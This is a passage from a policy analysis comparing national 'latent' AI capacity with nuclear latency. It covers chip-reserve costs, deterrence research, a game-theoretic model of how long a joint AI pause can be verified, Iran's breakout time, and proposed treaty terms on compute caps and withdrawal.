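Leicht's figures for chips and data centres come to between $92,000 and $100,000 for each chip of the B200's generation. This example uses $100,000 and assumes that the leader has a million such chips and the state wants a tenth as many. The state's 100,000 chips, about as many as the European Union plans for one gigafactory, would initially cost $10 billion. The example also assumes, for illustration, that 1 per cent of the chips fail each year and that the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year.

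If the leader grows 2.5-fold a year, g is about 0.92, and the state starts by buying chips at a rate of 93,000 a year. Because the leader keeps growing, the state buys about 151,000 in the first year. The table counts all computing power in today's chips and assumes the state pays the price at the start of each year.

| Year | Chips to add, leader growing 2.5-fold a year | Price per chip | Bill | Bill if the leader doubles only every two years |
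|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151,000 | $100,000 | $15.1 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2 | 378,000 | $70,000 | $26.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 3 | 944,000 | $49,000 | $46.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 4 | 2,359,000 | $34,300 | $80.9 billion | $4.1 billion |

With the faster growth, the state spends almost $179 billion over four years, including the first $10 billion, just to stay at a tenth of the leader's size. The leader would have to spend about ten times as much, or roughly $800 billion in the fourth year alone, so growth at this pace may well stop before then. With the slower growth, falling prices almost exactly offset the leader's expansion, and the state's bill stays a little above $4 billion a year. In the faster case, raising the chip failure rate from 1 to 9 per cent adds only 5 per cent to the first year's bill.

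Compare that with a state that keeps 100,000 chips and lets the leader move away. It has to replace about a thousand of them in the first year, for $100 million, and pay perhaps $160 million for electricity. The upkeep of a fixed capacity is therefore tiny next to the upkeep of a fixed share. (The fixed stock will need a complete replacement eventually, but the state can choose when, and later chips will do the same work for less.)

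By Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate of how capability grows with training compute, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power and equally good methods would be eight or nine months behind. Open-weight models are free and have been about four months behind. To match them with its own training, a state would need about a third of the leader's computing power, which would cost around $50 billion in the first year of the faster case. That spending makes sense only for a state that expects developers to stop releasing open-weight models, or that needs a model whose training it fully controls.

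### Does latency deter anyone?

Japan's nuclear latency is supposed to provide a bomb in an emergency, and Albessard argues that it also makes China and North Korea more cautious and puts pressure on the United States to keep strengthening its promise to defend Japan. If a reserve of AI capacity had similar effects, a government might think it worth a large expense even if it never used the reserve.

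In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann (2024) describes three ways a state can influence others with a bomb it hasn't built. It can threaten to build one if a rival misbehaves, as the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč did in 1977 when he warned that his country would arm itself if attacked. This is milder than a nuclear strike but still a punishment, because other governments don't want another nuclear-armed state. The state can also threaten to build a bomb during a war and use it against the attacker. Or it can leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. American commanders worried about a secret Iraqi bomb before the ground war of 1991, but they attacked anyway.

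All these threats also depend on a promise not to build the bomb if the rival holds back. A rival that expects the latent state to build it anyway has no reason to comply. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, argues that success is most likely when the state can produce fissile material, when it can reassure others that it isn't already heading for a bomb, and when the stakes are high enough to make its threat believable. He thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are particularly well placed.

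The statistical evidence is mixed. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that had built or begun building an enrichment or reprocessing plant between 1939 and 2012, ten of which went on to acquire nuclear weapons. They then checked, for every pair of states in each year from 1945 to 2000, whether one had started a militarised dispute with the other. Such disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. With other factors at their average values, a state with latent nuclear capacity was nearly 40 per cent less likely to be the target. The result held when they accounted for active weapons programmes.

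Fuhrmann and Tkach called the finding preliminary, with good reason. They counted a state as latent if it had even one laboratory-scale plant in operation, so their data include countries that were far from building a bomb. Latent states may also differ from others in ways the analysis didn't capture, and Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledged that they had shown only a correlation.

Two years later, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found that latent states were no less likely to be targets in violent disputes. These states were also more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes, and no more likely to succeed when they tried to coerce another state.

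The different outcomes may explain part of the disagreement. Perhaps the prospect of a new nuclear state discourages minor provocations but not attacks by governments that have already decided to fight. Violent disputes are also rarer, which makes a real effect harder to detect. In *Reaping Rewards*, Fuhrmann (2024) tries to get closer to cause and effect by examining what happens when a country first becomes latent. He looks at deadly disputes, international crises, deployments of American troops, and how closely other countries' policies align with the latent state's. He concludes that latency strengthens deterrence and influence but can also set off conflicts and arms races.

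Restraint seems to account for much of the difference between these outcomes. NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of a talk by Fuhrmann, reports that adversaries tend to adopt more favourable policies towards latent states that hold back, while states that actively pursue weapons risk preventive strikes. Similarly, Volpe's *Atomic Leverage* (2017) finds that states seeking concessions from Washington need enough latency to threaten convincingly to build a bomb, but not so much that they can't convincingly promise to stop.

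### Insurance and leverage

An AI reserve can serve as insurance against losing access to foreign models, or as leverage over the government that might cut off access. It works as insurance even if nobody else knows about it, but it gives the state leverage only if that government knows about the reserve, believes the state would use it and would dislike the result.

A fixed reserve is fairly easy to justify as insurance. Spread over six years, the 100,000 chips cost about $1.7 billion a year. Replacements, electricity and a team of 150 at Leicht's rates bring the total to around $3 billion a year. If the chance of a serious cutoff were one in twenty each year, the reserve would pay for itself by preventing $60 billion of damage when one came. That is a plausible loss for a bloc as large as the European Union once its banks, hospitals and tax offices depend on AI, though not for a small country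 on its own. Renting out the chips in normal times would greatly reduce the cost. Ward-Jackson and McBride make the same point about the engineers, who would do useful commercial work between crises.

Fuhrmann's conditions are harder to meet for AI. The nearest equivalent of producing fissile material is having enough chips for a large training run, and most countries import theirs. Stopping a nuclear breakout might require bombing a reprocessing plant, but the United States could stop or slow most AI breakouts by refusing export licences, which is cheaper and far less dangerous. Only a state that already had the chips installed could ignore such a refusal.

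The stakes, by contrast, could be high enough to make a threat to switch models believable. A government whose hospitals had lost their software would obviously switch to its own model, and doing so would harm it far less than using a nuclear weapon would. But nobody would fear the threat much, because a European model several months behind the frontier would take some customers from American companies without endangering the United States as another country's bomb might. It would therefore do little to deter Washington, and there would be little need for reassurance.

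Delay also weakens a response more in AI than in nuclear weapons. A bomb that Japan built a year after a war began could still destroy a city. But a state that started training a model in response to a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks would suffer months of damage before the model was ready, and the attacker would probably have a better one by then.

A good-enough reserve can make a cutoff less rewarding for the supplier. Fuhrmann distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt the attacker, from deterrence by denial, which makes the attack less likely to succeed. Latent nuclear weapons deter mostly by punishment, whereas an AI reserve deters by denial, because a supplier gains little by threatening to withdraw a model that its customer can replace in a week. The effect is modest and limited to the jobs that the replacement can do. Leicht's coercion shield does threaten punishment,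 but that threat depends on lithography machines, not on a latent ability to train models.

A reserve large enough to threaten the leaders' position would give a state more leverage, but it would reach Volpe's upper limit. Washington might see it as an attempt to reach the frontier and a reason to stop selling chips. Leicht hopes the Americans would tolerate his allied project because they would dismiss its chances. A state that wanted leverage would need the Americans to take its reserve seriously while it was still buying their chips.

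## What happens to latent capacity when everyone pauses?

Holding a constant share of the leader's computing power is expensive mainly because the leader keeps growing. If the leaders also paused under an agreement, the frontier would stop advancing, and a latent AI power would face a fixed threshold, much as a latent nuclear power does. A stored open-weight model that was four months behind the frontier when the pause began would still be four months behind after three years of the pause.

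Chips would still accumulate unless the agreement also covered them. Companies would keep buying them to serve customers, and each year a state that kept buying could train a model matching the best ones from before the pause in less time. A state that pauses alone falls behind, but if everyone pauses, it keeps its place and may also need less and less time to break out.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies this effect. Gan examines how long two rival powers could maintain a pause if either might secretly resume work.

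### How long a follower needs to catch up

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Capability runs from 0 (AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI that outperforms human scientists in every field), so the race is between future systems.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so the follower learns less from the leader as the gap narrows.

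In the simplest version, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. Three quantities then determine how long it takes to catch up with a leader that has halted:

- a, the progress the follower makes each month through its own research
- G₀, the gap between the two countries when the leader halts
- δ, the fraction of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month

When the gap is G, it shrinks by a + δG a month. It reaches zero after

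T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

T* is the catch-up time in months. The ratio u is the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate of progress from its own research, measured at the moment the leader halts. If u is 4, the follower is progressing four times as fast from diffusion as from its own research.

For a follower that is six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up, u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.13. Without diffusion, the follower would need almost 30 months to close the gap through its own research. With diffusion, it closes about 69 per cent of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest, because by then it has little left to learn from the leader.

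### Why the time shrinks during a joint pause

The full model adds growth in computing power, which doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. Better AI also speeds up research. If both countries pause, their AI capabilities stay where they are but they keep adding chips, so the later a follower cheats, the more computing power it starts with.

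| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month to deter cheating | Would both countries pay for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

After two years the follower has enough computing power to do its own research four times as fast, but its catch-up time has only about halved, because more chips don't speed up diffusion.

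The last two columns come from a simple game. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond, and 1.0 if both race. Inspectors make findings at an average rate of m a month. If they catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up racing. The chance of a finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay as long as

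m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Each country gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Monitoring can deter cheating within that limit only if w is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months after 18.9 months of the pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but each country would lose more from the monitoring than it gained from the agreement.

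The agreement can hold even if the inspectors aren't very good. At the minimum level of monitoring, they have only about a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret programme in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that feared for its survival would probably want a higher chance of detection.

How long cooperation can last depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The limit falls to month 14.8 if the leader needs a month to restart, and to month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months. A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend the limit to month 25.5, because it would make cooperation safer and so worth more to both.

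Rivals with similar resources have less time. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up, even without diffusion. The follower needs less than six months because it now has more chips than the leader had when making the same progress. At the assumed monitoring cost, two such countries couldn't begin an agreement, but at half that cost they could.

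### How far to trust the dates

The month 18.9 result depends on one set of assumptions in one preprint. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and acknowledges having no evidence to guide the choice of two values behind them. The model also takes its initial 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That group's "Plan A" scenario includes a five-year pause, far longer than the model's main example would support.

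Being overtaken also counts as a serious loss in the model, even though the follower's lead may not last. If the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waits until the end, the follower gets ahead, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Overtaking matters in the game only if a country can do something valuable with a temporary lead.

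For latent capacity, the biggest limitation is that Gan's follower stays active. It ran a full-speed programme until the pause, and it keeps buying chips and doing safety research throughout. Suppose instead that a state had let its programme lapse, bought no chips and lost 9 per cent of its remaining stock each year. On the simple formula, its catch-up time would rise from 12 months to about 12.6 after two years, before counting the loss of staff. A joint pause protects such a state's position, but it doesn't reduce the time needed to put neglected capacity to use.

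### Iran's one-year breakout time

Nuclear negotiators have faced a similar problem. Before the 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers, American officials thought Iran would need two to three months to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. They wanted to extend that to at least a year, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond.

Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, of which roughly 10,000 were running. The agreement allowed it to enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them. It also limited Iran's stockpile to 300 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia.

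Removing the stock mattered because most enrichment work comes early. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. By the standard formula, a bomb's worth of uranium takes roughly 5,000 units if a state starts with natural uranium, but about 1,300 if it starts with plenty of uranium already enriched to 3.67 per cent. Iran's older centrifuges each did around 0.9 units a year, which gives the following rough times.

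| | Large stock of low-enriched uranium | Starting from natural uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 centrifuges | Under 2 months | Nearly 7 months |
| 5,060 centrifuges | Over 3 months | About 13 months |

Neither limit would have been enough without the other. (The 300 kg that Iran could keep would have saved it about two months, and rearranging the centrifuges would have added some time.)

Iran's breakout time stayed long only while the 2015 nuclear agreement's limits lasted. President Obama conceded that year that it could shrink almost to zero after 13 to 15 years, once Iran had more advanced centrifuges. It shrank much sooner, after the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran rebuilt its stock of enriched uranium. In February 2023, the Pentagon official Colin Kahl told Congress that Iran would need about 12 days to produce enough fissile material for one bomb.

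### Capping chips, training runs and research

Chips are the nearest AI equivalent of centrifuges, since the number of each determines how fast a state can work. Trained weights resemble enriched uranium, because both store work that a state needn't repeat. Better training methods are like better centrifuge designs, because both get more out of the same number of machines. An agreement could limit any of these.

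Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would limit all three in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would last, possibly for decades, until developers could proceed safely.

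Scher and colleagues' draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. BLOOM could have been trained with approval, but Falcon 180B, at nearly four times the limit, would have been illegal. They set the limit below what recent models used because they expect better methods to get more out of each calculation.

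A cap on training runs does little by itself to lengthen breakout time, because the chips are still there. At a realistic 400 trillion calculations a second each, 100,000 H100s would pass the limit in about seven hours and complete a run 100 times as large in about a month. This is like Iran promising to enrich no further than 3.67 per cent but keeping all its centrifuges and uranium. Finke also points out that a cap on training compute wouldn't fully stop frontier AI from advancing, since developers would still find better data and methods.

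The draft therefore controls chips too. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared building open to inspectors. The treaty's governing council could also limit annual chip production to replacements and modest growth, to prevent a fast breakout. In Gan's model, if computing power stopped growing completely, the follower's catch-up time would not shrink.

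The Iran agreement reduced the number of centrifuges, but Scher and colleagues don't propose reducing the existing number of chips, and they accept that this leaves breakout times short. They estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They decided against this because the world would lose the useful services today's models provide, and because they think inspectors can track chips and check how they are used. This second reason is the weakest point in their comparison with nuclear safeguards, since they write in their own draft that verifying chip use still needs a lot of research.

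Limits on chips would also lose their effect if methods kept improving. Sixteen H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. If the computation needed for a given result fell threefold a year, then after two years of progress the same chips could match the result of that two-year run in about 80 days. The draft therefore bans research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training a model across many unmonitored sites.

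Under a research ban, a dormant team's methods would go out of date more slowly, because nobody else could legally improve on them. But its members would have less chance to practise, and the ban would also cover teaching and publishing prohibited research. Over several decades, the knowledge of how to carry out the largest training runs could fade everywhere, much as MacKenzie and Spinardi thought knowledge of weapons design might. Smaller approved runs would preserve some of the skill, but they wouldn't provide experience of faults that appear only at full size.

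The agreement couldn't remove existing models the way Iran's uranium was removed. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and no government can collect every copy. The draft instead limits further training of existing models to 10²³ calculations, and enforcing that limit again depends on controlling the chips.

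### Four months' notice or twelve

A state deciding whether to join would also want to know how it could leave. Most arms control treaties allow withdrawal after a notice period. The 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic weapons required six months' notice, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an AI agreement, so that members are free to resume before a country outside it catches up. In the scenario behind this recommendation, the outside country was far behind but has just obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit, and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so a longer notice period could leave members still waiting when the outsider was ready to train.

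This is a cautious choice, because the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take 12 months to build, and the outsider would still have to train its model after that. Finke also assumes that members can't reliably see an outsider's computing power growing. With good monitoring, they could start the notice period earlier, so a longer one would be tolerable. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause.

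Under Finke's plan, the agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state that joined would therefore give up frontier AI for a fairly short time, with a way out if circumstances changed.

Notice of withdrawal also gives the other members a warning they wouldn't get from secret cheating. If Gan's follower left openly after two years, it would wait four months and then take almost six to catch up, so the leader would have nearly ten months to respond. This gives the other members some reason to keep legal withdrawal bearable, since a state that can't leave openly may be more tempted to cheat.

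Scher and colleagues' draft makes withdrawal much harder. A state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before it leaves. Even then, other countries could act against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. They would normally start with sanctions, but the draft also permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. It cites the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

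### What the right to leave is worth

The table gives estimates of how long a state would need to reach the frozen frontier after giving notice. The first three rows use Finke's four-month notice period and Gan's catch-up times, and assume the state prepares while it waits.

| Position of the leaving state | What it takes with it | Time to reach the frozen frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Active follower, two years into a pause with growing chip stocks | Its chips, staff and models | About 10 months |
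| Active follower, chip numbers fixed | Its chips, staff and models | About 16 months |
| State with a team but no large cluster | Its staff and models | 16 to 24 months, if someone sells it chips |
| Any state under the draft by Scher and colleagues | Its staff and any models it has copied | Possibly a decade or more, if others allow it |

All of these times assume that the leaders stay paused, but they might restart, since a large follower's departure would give them a strong reason to. The frontier would then move again, and the departing state would be free to train but would probably not catch up. Leaving is therefore worth much more to a state that wants a model of a fixed standard, such as one good enough to run its own public services during a cutoff, than to a state that wants to match the leaders.

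A state without chips also needs a seller, because the right to train a model is of little use without hardware. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but they would normally have to refuse to sell them to non-members. A country that imports its chips would therefore lose its supply if it left, and it couldn't keep its option to train models by refusing to join.

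The NPT has looser terms for a state that leaves. If Japan withdrew, the treaty itself wouldn't require it to hand over its separated plutonium, although its agreements with suppliers would still apply. Scher and colleagues want stricter terms for AI because they believe that a single country building superintelligence would endanger everyone, whereas the world has so far survived several new nuclear powers.

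A government asked to give up frontier AI should therefore ask for different things in return under each arrangement. Under Finke's terms, it would keep most of its option to build frontier AI later and would stop falling further behind, so it could reasonably join in return for little more than proof that the leaders had stopped too. Under the stricter terms, it would lose almost all of that option and would have good reason to ask for guaranteed access to chips and existing models, as well as a say in when the pause ends. The draft's rules on chip sales go some way towards guaranteeing access, but the draft initially reserves the final decisions for Washington and Beijing.
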